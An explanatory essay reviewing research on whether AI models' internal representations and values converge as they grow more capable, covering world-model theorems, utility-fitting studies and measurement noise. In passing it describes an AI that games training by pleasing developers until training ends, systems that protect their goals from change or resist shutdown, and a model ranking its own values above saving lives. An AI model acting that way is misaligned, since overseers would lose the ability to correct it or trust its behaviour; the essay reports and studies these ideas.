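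Suppose dogs are present in 5 per cent of all moments but in 50 per cent of the moments close to when a lead appears. Dogs then occur near leads ten times as often as chance predicts, and the PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. The same ratio will hold for photographs of dogs and leads, and for the words. The two networks may use completely different vectors, but the inner product for "dog" and "lead" will be the same in both, apart from the constant.

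Some real data supports this. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and separately from text. Both estimates roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception.

Step 4 is the least realistic. As Huh and colleagues admit, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also predicts complete agreement on distances, but You and colleagues found that real networks fall short of this. PMI is only one candidate for what networks are converging on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus.

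Even if we grant every step, the proof depends on how often things occur together, which is the same for all learners. There is no obvious equivalent fact that would make final goals converge. Networks that learn from human writing will all find "torture" near "wrong" far more often than chance would predict. But this teaches them what people value, which they can know without sharing those values.

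### What could penalise a goal?

In pre-training, a network's score depends only on how well it predicts the next word, so a goal would affect that score only if it changed the predictions.

Reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely by rewarding it, does put pressure on goals. If pursuing a goal leads to behaviour that scores badly, training will tend to weaken that goal. But developers decide what scores well, and two companies can reward opposite behaviour. They can't choose the facts in the same way, such as whether dogs lay eggs. If there are moral facts, as moral realists hold, then a goal could be mistaken in something like the way a belief can, but training would tend to correct the mistake only if it lowered the network's score.

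Training on more tasks would narrow the range of goals only if some of the tasks brought those goals into conflict. A household robot trained to wash dishes, fold laundry and water plants might want to help its owner, to win the owner's approval, or to stay in operation so that it can one day count grains of sand. All three goals lead to clean dishes while the owner is watching, and adding a fourth chore would not change that. Training could separate them with a task on which they lead to different actions, such as a request to let the owner switch the robot off for good.

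Varied training may even produce more goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to seek targets with particular features, such as being red or cross-shaped, and then rated how strongly the agents favoured each feature. Agents whose training had covered more features pursued more goals. The order of training also mattered. When the second target shared one feature with the first, agents valued its new feature much less than when both features were new. Two agents that finish training on the same target can therefore value different features of it.

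Greater size can help a network find the best solution when there is one, but it doesn't favour any one goal when several score equally well in training. It might even increase the number of goals that score equally well, because a network that understands it is in training could score well with almost any goal by giving developers what they want until training ends. A weaker network could not do this, so its score would be better evidence of its goal.

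Networks can still converge when many solutions score equally well, though. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study a network whose layers only multiply and add. Many settings of its numbers compute the same function and score equally well, but almost all of them give different representations. Developers usually train networks on small random batches of examples, which in effect adds a slight penalty for settings that lead to large adjustments. This penalty breaks the tie, so networks of different widths and depths, trained on differently transformed versions of the same data, all arrive at the same representation in every layer, apart from rotation and scale. Ziyin and Chuang point out that this convergence doesn't depend on training for multiple tasks, and that the tied solutions are equally simple because they all compute the same function.

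Perhaps a side effect of training could break ties between goals in the same way. If so, goals might converge even though nothing scores them as right or wrong. But this convergence would depend on the training method, so it might not hold for a developer who used a different one. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, perfect agreement disappears if developers add weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small.

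### Does simplicity apply to goals as well?

The preference for simple solutions seems the most likely of the three pressures to act on goals directly, since a network has to store whatever it pursues in the same numbers as what it knows. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has set out an argument along these lines. He offers it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking and does not claim to endorse it:

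1. Intelligence is largely a matter of finding patterns, and patterns allow a system to describe more of the world in fewer terms. More intelligent systems will therefore have more compressed representations.
2. A system has to represent its goals too, so the same pressure will simplify them.
3. The simplest goals apply everywhere and add up the value of many small, separate parts. An example is the goal of making as many copies as possible of some tiny pattern.
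4. So the goals of very intelligent systems will tend towards goals of this kind.

Rewarding good behaviour might not prevent this. If a system behaves well only as a means to something else, its behaviour will be much the same whatever its final goal. Training on behaviour then has little effect on that goal, and the pressure towards simplicity can still change it. Ngo compares the result to the most extreme utilitarians, who start out valuing many things, such as honesty and dignity, and end up wanting only to maximise pleasure.

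If Ngo's argument is right, shared causes act on both representations and goals, but they push goals away from human values without making them all converge on a single goal. For every tiny pattern there is an equally simple goal of copying it, so two systems could both end up with very simple goals and still compete for the same matter to make different patterns.

Simpler representations may not lead to simpler goals, because better concepts can shorten the description of a goal without changing what would satisfy it. For example, a gardener who waters the roses on the 2nd, 4th, 6th and so on up to the 30th can describe the plan more briefly after learning the word "even", but will still water them on the same days.

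Ngo replies that some goals can't survive a change of concepts. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth has to want something else after learning that the earth is round. They might set out for one of the poles, go into space or decide that they really wanted to explore the unknown. This example shows that learning can change goals as well as plans, but not that it makes goals converge, because two explorers who both learn that the earth is round could replace the old goal with different new ones.

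Ngo also discusses several doubts of his own. One is that highly compressed knowledge is slow to use, which is why chemists don't work out every reaction from particle physics. Intelligent systems may therefore organise their knowledge around a few principles while keeping most of the detail. Another is that goals are much less constrained than beliefs, which have to match reality. Ngo answers that conflicting goals make it hard to act coherently, so a system would still benefit from organising them. He takes a third doubt more seriously, which is that a system has a reason to protect its goals from change, since a changed goal would no longer serve the present one. A system might accept some loss of simplicity, or even of intelligence, to keep its present goals.

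### What a capable agent has to know

The pressure from many tasks has a more exact counterpart in a theorem about agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They assume the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
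- The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and the chances of each result of each action never change.
- The agent can see which state it is in, and its choices involve no randomness.
- The agent accepts goals from outside. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between several such sequences.
- On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

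The proof is a recipe for recovering the world model by asking the agent to choose. Suppose action *a* leads to outcome G with probability 0.8, and a researcher wants to find this number without looking inside the agent. The researcher sets a goal that the agent can satisfy in either of two ways. It can try *a* ten times and get G at most *r* times, or it can try *a* ten times and get G more than *r* times. Each option begins with a different move, so the agent's first move reveals which one it has chosen. These are the chances of success:

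| *r* | At most *r* | More than *r* | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 8 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | at most 9 |

An agent that always picks the better option switches between 7 and 8. The researcher can conclude that the probability that *a* leads to G is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more attempts would narrow the range. An agent that wrongly thought the probability was 0.5 would switch much earlier. At *r* = 5 it would choose "at most 5", which has a 3 per cent chance of success, over an option with a 97 per cent chance. So an agent can't be good at goals like these if its beliefs about *a* are badly wrong.

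Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered probability *P* is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.8 and an agent half as successful as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.08 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 0.03 if it can handle 801. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate models, even if they often fail.

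The strictest assumption is that the agent must do reasonably well on every goal up to a certain length. Richens and colleagues trained agents that didn't meet it, in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model still became more accurate on average as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The method fails above that limit because an agent that chose between the two options by coin toss would be at least half as successful as the best agent without knowing anything about *a*. Another version of the proof requires a much smaller range of goals, only those that offer a choice between two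 sequences.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, but the proof for that case uses goals that the agent can satisfy by moving at random after its first move. The agent therefore only has to judge which option is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if the agent had to be quick, or if the goals concerned only what the agent could observe.

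### Why one model can serve many goals

In all these proofs, the researcher supplies the goals. A taxi driver who can reach any address in a city must know its streets, but we can't infer from that knowledge where the driver goes on a day off. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with an accurate world model can use it to plan for any well-defined objective.

The paper also relates its result to two older methods. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. The paper's own method derives a world model from behaviour and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so a world model alone doesn't determine a goal.

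The theorem implies much less about an agent with one fixed goal, since the researcher can't vary the goal and watch the agent's choices change. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) explains that different world models can lead to the same values and the same best behaviour for a single reward. In a maze with one exit, for example, the value of each position depends only on its distance from the exit. Two mazes with different layouts can give the same distances, so an agent that knows only the values can't tell which one it is in. In a more extreme case, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

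Most real agents fall in between. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) shows that competence at a particular set of goals guarantees accurate knowledge only of the transitions those goals depend on. An agent that shops online may need to know exactly what the checkout button does but can be wrong about the rest of the site. Two agents specialized for different tasks might therefore share little of their world models.

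An agent with a single final goal can still need broad knowledge. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips would need to mine metal, build factories and deal with people who objected. Together, these instrumental goals could require a world model about as broad as that of an agent that took instructions from anyone.

### Two agents that agree on every fact

We can make the separation completely explicit with two actions and two outcomes. Action *a* leads to G with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. Action *b* leads to G with probability 0.3 and to B with probability 0.7. One agent values only G and the other values only B. If each gives 1 to the outcome it values and 0 to the other, their expected utilities are:

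| Action | For the agent that values G | For the agent that values B |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The two agents agree on every fact, but the one that values G always picks *a* and the one that values B always picks *b*.

Suppose both agents start with the false belief that *a* leads to G only 20 per cent of the time. The agent that values G will choose *b* and get G three times in ten, when choosing *a* would have got it G eight times in ten. The agent that values B will choose *a* and get B twice in ten, when choosing *b* would have got it B seven times in ten. Both do badly by their own standards, so both have a reason to correct the belief, and both will arrive at 80 per cent. But nothing that happens to either agent gives it a reason to change what it values.

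A false belief can get in the way of almost any goal, so even agents with opposite goals have reason to correct the same mistakes. Goals have no comparable test that all agents would recognise, which is the main difference between convergence in representations and convergence in values.

### How much does similarity reveal about goals?

If networks represented the world in much the same way regardless of what developers trained them to do, similar representations in two networks would be very weak evidence about either network's goals.

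Suppose we think two systems have a 30 per cent chance of having the same final goals, and then we learn that their representations are similar. If similar representations were 90 per cent likely given the same goals and 80 per cent likely given different ones, the chance of shared goals would rise only to about 33 per cent. If similar representations were equally likely either way, the chance would stay at 30 per cent. So the more universal representational convergence is, the less we can learn about goals from it.

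Representations depend partly on what developers train a network to do. Huh and colleagues found that the caption-trained CLIP models became less similar to language models after further training to classify photographs. They also expect that highly specialised systems might not converge. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, transforming the inputs leaves the shared representation intact, but transforming the answers the network has to give breaks it. Different representations can therefore be evidence that two networks were trained differently.

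But a training objective is the score that the training process uses to adjust a network, which is different from a goal the network itself pursues. A network that learned to label photographs may not have any goals. If a network does acquire goals, they can differ from the objective, as they did for the agents that had to reach a red cross and came to favour its colour and shape to different degrees. So the finding that representations converge across objectives supports the claim that they would converge across goals only by analogy.

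### How goals affect what a system represents

A system's goals affect what is worth representing. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. In the same wood, a forester might notice the age of the trees and a birdwatcher the nests. If two systems make the same fine distinctions, this could be a sign that they care about the same things.

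The distinctions a system represents are weaker evidence of its goals when the system can do many tasks. A language model has to answer questions from both foresters and birdwatchers, so it needs the distinctions both groups use, regardless of which, if either, it cares about.

Opposite goals can also require the same distinctions. A doctor and a poisoner both need to know which mushrooms are deadly, in what dose, and how soon symptoms appear. They might sort a basket of mushrooms in the same way. An observer could reasonably guess from this that both cared whether people lived or died, but could not tell which of them wanted the patient to live.

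## Do the values of language models become more alike with capability?

An accurate world model doesn't determine an agent's goals, so researchers have to measure whether models' values are becoming more alike. In the best-known study, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. But less capable models also answered less consistently, and inconsistency alone can make two models' values look different.

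### Turning choices into utilities

The study used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. Some concern only the model ("You receive a kayak"), while others concern everyone, such as an asteroid strike or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The researchers showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders. A model with no preference will often pick "A" every time, and averaging over both orders counts this as an even split.

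The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. The researchers concentrated on pairs whose utilities seemed close and on outcomes that had come up least often. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance that a language model prefers *x* to *y* is then

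P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a number, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Suppose lower poverty has an average utility of 1.3 and a kayak has 0.3, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose lower poverty about 84 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities are the averages that, together with the fitted variances, best match all the answers.

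Each language model ends up with a list of 500 numbers. To compare two models, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of their lists:

similarity = Σ *u*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub> / √(Σ *u*<sub>i</sub>² × Σ *v*<sub>i</sub>²)

Here *u*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>i</sub> are the utilities that the two models give to outcome *i*. The score is 1 if one list is a scaled-up copy of the other and −1 if the two are exact opposites.

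### What rose with capability

Mazeika and colleagues ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that similarity rose substantially towards the top of the order. They also grouped each model with the four whose MMLU scores were closest and found that utilities varied less within higher-scoring groups. Both trends held across model families, and they conclude that larger models adopt more similar value systems.

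The newest models in the study came out in late 2024, and several generations have followed. The trend may not have continued in newer models, just as the growing similarity between language and vision models seems to have flattened on some measures. The study tested only chat versions, so all the models had been through post-training.

Even a real rise in agreement could come from better knowledge. One of the outcomes is that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2 per cent to fight inflation. Two models that care equally about prices and jobs could disagree about this if only one of them knows what higher interest rates do. If the other model learned this, their utilities for the rate rise would become more alike without any change in what either model valued for its own sake.

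Mazeika and colleagues found signs that models evaluate outcomes by their consequences. In 20 small scenarios, each starting state led to a good or bad ending with some probability. Larger models' utilities for the starting states more closely matched the value of the endings they led to. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work reduced the chance of promotion. So if world models converge, fitted utilities should also converge to some extent, at least for outcomes that matter mainly as means to something else.

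### Could noise produce the same trend?

Stronger models in the study were more decisive and contradicted themselves less. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed such a cycle.

To see why this matters, suppose we put the same questions to one model twice and fit its utilities each time. The correlation between the two sets is the reliability of the measurement. If a model often answers at random, its reliability will be low, and its utilities will look unlike anyone else's. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studies how irrelevant text changes models' answers to test questions, gives the standard formula for this effect:

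observed agreement = true agreement × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The formula is for correlations, but it also applies to cosine similarity when each list of utilities averages zero. The reliabilities below are illustrative, and true agreement is 0.7 in every row.

| Pair of models | Reliabilities | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.28 |
| One weak, one strong | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.42 |
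| Two strong models | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.63 |

Observed agreement more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, although the models' values are no more alike. A chart of these scores by model capability would look much like a chart of converging values.

How much of the published trend comes from noise depends on how reliable the fitted utilities are, and they can be reliable even when a model's answers are inconsistent. A model that chooses a kayak over a horse 60 per cent of the time will often contradict itself, but researchers can still estimate that percentage accurately if they ask enough questions. Ten repetitions and many comparisons per outcome may have averaged out much of the noise.

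However, the Thurstonian model predicted the choices of weaker models less well. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities changed little when they translated the questions, changed the punctuation, relabelled the options or surrounded the questions with software logs. But they ran these tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and noise would matter most among the weakest models.

The correction divides observed agreement by its ceiling, the highest score that the noise allows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains that two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 can't agree beyond about 0.85, the square root of 0.80 × 0.90. In the table above, the ceiling for two weak models is 0.4, so dividing their observed agreement of 0.28 by 0.4 recovers the true agreement of 0.7. The paper also warns that dividing by a low ceiling amplifies noise, so the corrected score would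 be least trustworthy for the weakest models.

Mazeika and colleagues compare uncorrected similarities, and no published study seems to have applied the correction to the trend in values. Applying it would take little extra work. Researchers could split each model's answers in half, fit utilities to each half, and estimate the reliability from how closely the two sets of utilities match.

*Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) applied the correction in a related area, comparing how models judge objects such as jars and bookshelves on scales such as elegant to messy. Before correction, the models tended to agree more about the kinds of object they rated more reliably, but the correlation between agreement and reliability fell from 0.47 to 0.10 after correction. Agreement still ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 across kinds of object, so noise explained only some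 of the differences in agreement.

### Does agreement grow with size in other tests?

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a test in which models choose between actions. In one of its 3,000 dilemmas, an AI system learns that another AI has been manipulating its test results. Shutting the other AI down would stop trials that are helping terminally ill patients, so honesty conflicts with protecting them.

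The researchers had a language model label each action with the values that support it, and sorted these values into 16 classes drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Each time a model chose an action, they counted a win for the values supporting it over those supporting the alternative. They used these wins to rate each value, much as chess players are rated from game results, and ranked the values by rating.

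All the flagship models ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. The models split the same way on a dilemma in which an AI teacher is told to grade only the technique of a student's essay, but the essay contains a hidden plea for help about trouble at home. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report their concern to a person, and GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

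Model size made little difference to values in most families, including Llama 3.1, where the largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Ministral were exceptions. Longer reasoning also had little effect. If capability made values more alike, we might expect large and small models from one developer to differ more than they did.

The result doesn't refute utility convergence, though. A ranking of 16 broad values could stay the same while hundreds of more specific preferences changed. The ranking also averages over thousands of dilemmas, which removes much of the noise. This could be why small models that look erratic on individual choices still rank the values much as large models do.

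Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 newer models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one it had picked, so its choice had a consequence. Because many of these models score near the top of MMLU, the researchers used a newer index to measure capability.

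In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments. They liked one category of artificial questions even more, which the researchers made by letting models write whatever they wanted and then working out questions that would lead to similar writing. Models almost always chose these over questions from real people. Across the ten categories of question, the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79.

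Agreement was lower when the models chose between pieces of professional work. Scientific and technical jobs ranked highest and real estate lowest, but the correlations between models were only about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs had correlations close to zero or slightly negative. Each correlation is a rough estimate because the rankings covered only nine industries. Two random rankings of nine industries could easily have a correlation of 0.35 or -0.35.

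As in the 2025 study, more capable models made more consistent choices. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. On the professional work, the trend was no longer significant after Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second.

On the professional tasks, models tended to agree more with others of similar capability. This is hard to explain by noise alone, because if every model had the same underlying preferences plus some noise, two weak models should agree less than a weak and a strong one, as in the table above. The models seem to fall into groups with somewhat different preferences. This supports the idea that preferences change with capability, but stronger models also tend to be newer, so changes in training could have the same effect. The pattern also doesn't establish that strong models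 agree with each other more than weak ones do.

### Broad values that many models share

Several studies find high agreement among models but don't test whether it grows with capability. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed replies to everyday questions to 44 models and asked the models how close each reply was to their own thoughts. The researchers scored each value using only replies whose appeal to human readers correlated with the readers' own values. Models generally scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on tradition, power and achievement.

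*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found almost perfect agreement among ten American and Chinese models in the values their choices reflected. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that reflect different values. They counted how often each model chose actions reflecting each of ten values. The correlation between these counts was at least 0.99 for every pair of models, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

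Two models can have similar totals for all ten values and still disagree about many individual dilemmas. For example, if both choose the cautious action in half of all dilemmas, their totals for caution will match even if they never choose it in the same dilemma. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human totals contain much more noise. Each person answered about 110 questions, while nearly all the models answered 15,000 in five different wordings. The average of the people's answers correlated with the average model at 0.99. The models therefore seem to have priorities close to the average person's, but to vary much less from one another than people do.

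Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models describe themselves by writing their own instructions. Each model started with empty instructions and could rewrite them repeatedly, testing each draft in practice conversations, until it decided to stop. In some runs the task was to become better or happier, and in others there was no assigned goal. Across 54 runs, clarity, curiosity and honesty were the only values that appeared in most runs of every model, and they were present from the first draft. No model wrote itself a value oriented towards deception or power-seeking.

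Beyond this core, the models differed. For example, GPT-4o wrote more about care and growth than the others did, and Grok-4 wrote more about playfulness. Stroganov also compared the sets of value words in the final instructions by dividing the number of words that two sets shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Two runs of the same model averaged only 0.59, so the average of 0.48 for runs of different models is fairly high.

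The models wrote these values down, but what they wrote may have little effect on what they do. GPT-4o kept the same core values through 101 rewrites in one run. A judge that compared answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites couldn't reliably tell which were better.

### Do the values hold when the task changes?

Language models usually face choices between outcomes while doing a task, such as writing an essay. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) therefore places the same choices inside different tasks. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money and threats to the model itself. Five models compared every pair of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task, making 122,500 choices each.

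Rankings of outcomes from two different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order barely changed. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model ranks six outcomes in this order, from best to worst:

1. Preventing a death in Europe
2. Preventing a death in Asia
3. Saving 100 dogs
4. Saving 100 cats
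5. A mass extinction
6. A nuclear war

If another task reversed the order within each of the three pairs, every outcome would change rank, but the correlation between the two rankings would still be 0.83. The obvious differences between saving lives, saving pets and catastrophe account for most of the score. Similarly, two models can disagree on every close question and still correlate highly over a very mixed list of outcomes, much as networks can share broad categories while arranging the items within them differently.

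The changes were smallest for world events, where nuclear war always ranked near the bottom, and larger for human life, animals and the model's own survival. With no task, or when writing a news article or a Reddit post, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing one death in any of the seven regions higher than preventing changes to its own values. This order reversed for two regions when it was writing a video script and for six when writing a school essay.

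Exchange rates, the ratios between the utilities of two outcomes, changed more than ranks did. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, had found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues found that, for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. A model that treats one outcome as worth ten of another during one task could treat it as worth about 25 during a different one.

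| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Typical change in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68-fold |

Some of the change in exchange rates must be noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest. But noise should affect the weakest model most, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the five, had the smallest changes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest. A more capable model may answer a repeated question more consistently within one setting but vary more between settings. Five models are too few to establish this as a general rule.

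Trhlik and colleagues also found that changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices between countries in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent. This helps explain why utilities were so stable in the earlier tests with new punctuation and option labels.

In the same experiment, all five models ranked countries in the Global South higher than usual when writing a video script, and countries in the Global North higher than usual when given no task. So the models may adapt to context in similar ways, as well as having similar preferences. However, the 2025 evidence of convergence comes from questions asked without a task. To find out whether models also converge when given tasks, researchers would have to compare them within each task.

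Other studies find that measurements depend on the setting. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, the ranking of 11 models from sacred to secular had an average correlation of 0.79 between languages, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), models named the highest tax they would pay in various scenarios. Letting them reason before answering multiplied the amounts by 2.8 for Claude Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o.

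### Rewriting a model's utilities

Developers can also change a model's preferences without making it more or less capable. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility control, and they tried it by giving a small model the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly:

1. They drew profiles from US census data, including age, occupation, income and state, and assigned each imaginary citizen to one of the two main parties.
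2. For each pair of outcomes, a large Llama model played six citizens and voted as each of them.
3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 of these questions so that its chance of choosing an outcome matched the assembly's share of votes.
4. They tested it on 2,550 other questions.

Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The dataset had only 373 outcomes, so each appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The test therefore mostly shows that the new preferences extended to new pairings of familiar outcomes. The model's political preferences also moved away from their original bias, which suggests some wider effect.

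During training, the researchers penalised changes to the model's internal vectors on ordinary text to keep its general abilities intact, but its preferences still changed considerably. The penalty didn't cover the preference questions, so the vectors for those could still change. Even so, the result suggests that a model can acquire different preferences while keeping much of its general representation of the world.

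Preferences can change even without training. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. All of these utilities came from the same network, with the same world model. The simulated politicians reflect what the model knows about other people's preferences, so they may not reveal any goals of its own, and its answers as the Assistant may not either.

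### Do models act on their preferences?

If fitted utilities reflect goals, they should help predict what models do outside the test. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers are better evidence than more choices between "A" and "B", but the models were still only answering questions.

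Other comparisons show a much weaker link between what models say they value and what they choose. Huang and colleagues also gave their ten models a standard psychological questionnaire, in which respondents say how similar they are to various imaginary people. The values the models declared there correlated at only 0.32 with the values they enacted in the Reddit dilemmas. People were not much more consistent, at 0.41.

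Chiu and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between the values that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated and the values behind their choices in dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked directly, but it came first in their choices. Both measures relied on written answers, with nobody's privacy at stake, but the models still seem to respond very differently to "privacy" as an abstract word than to privacy in a particular case.

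Models can therefore give similar answers to one another on each of two tests, even when the two tests give conflicting results about what the models value. In Huang and colleagues' study, most pairs of models had correlations above 0.85 on the questionnaire and at least 0.99 on the dilemmas. These correlations don't show which test, if either, comes closer to measuring a model's final goal.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write an essay, grant summary, technical incident report or translation. If the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for some outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. Each model wrote one version for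 an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Judges who couldn't see the prize compared the two versions.

Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work and the judges could recognise it, since work produced when the researchers added an appeal for special effort won 76.8 per cent of the time.

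The gap could have innocent explanations. In three of the four groups of outcomes, every prize was lives saved, and the prizes differed only in whose lives they were. A person who would rather save lives in one country than another might still work equally hard for both. The models did respond when the prize was clearly harmful, and their work then won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no stated prize. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier research in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused. So preferences may affect what models recommend or agree to do without affecting how hard they try.

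Models that write alike can also act differently when they are given more to do. Wang and colleagues gave their 20 models some "free time". When the models could only write, 84 per cent of their 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory and attention. When they also had a computer and web search, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, for example, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These differences could be as superficial as the similarity between the essays, since the sessions were short and had no consequences.

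## Do models agree because they are capable or because they were trained alike?

If noise doesn't explain why the fitted utilities of stronger models look more alike, there are at least two other possible causes. Capable models may be learning something that any capable system would learn, or developers may be training their models in increasingly similar ways.

Suppose three newspapers report that a bridge has closed. Their agreement is good evidence if each paper sent its own reporter, but if all three copied one news agency, it is no stronger evidence than the agency's report alone. Agreement between sources is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they could have made errors independently.

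Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Twenty models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.9 models with uncorrelated errors, and adding more models could never bring that number above 2.

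Language models are not independent of one another. Many developers use Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, along with Wikipedia and collections of books. Nearly all of them use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and similar methods of post-training. Some also train their models on text that other models produced. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out in *Introducing talkie* that modern models are closely related because all of them learned from the web, either directly or through another model. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that fully independent training data is unattainable at the scale of today's models. Shared text could account for similarities in both representations and values.

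### Agreement on wrong answers

Wrong answers help more than correct ones to separate the two explanations. Two models with no training text in common could both learn that Paris is in France, so their agreement on a correct answer doesn't help much. If two models both miss a question with one right option and three wrong ones, and each chooses independently and at random among the wrong options, they will pick the same one a third of the time.

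Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much more agreement than that. On a set of 14,042 such questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random errors. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models.

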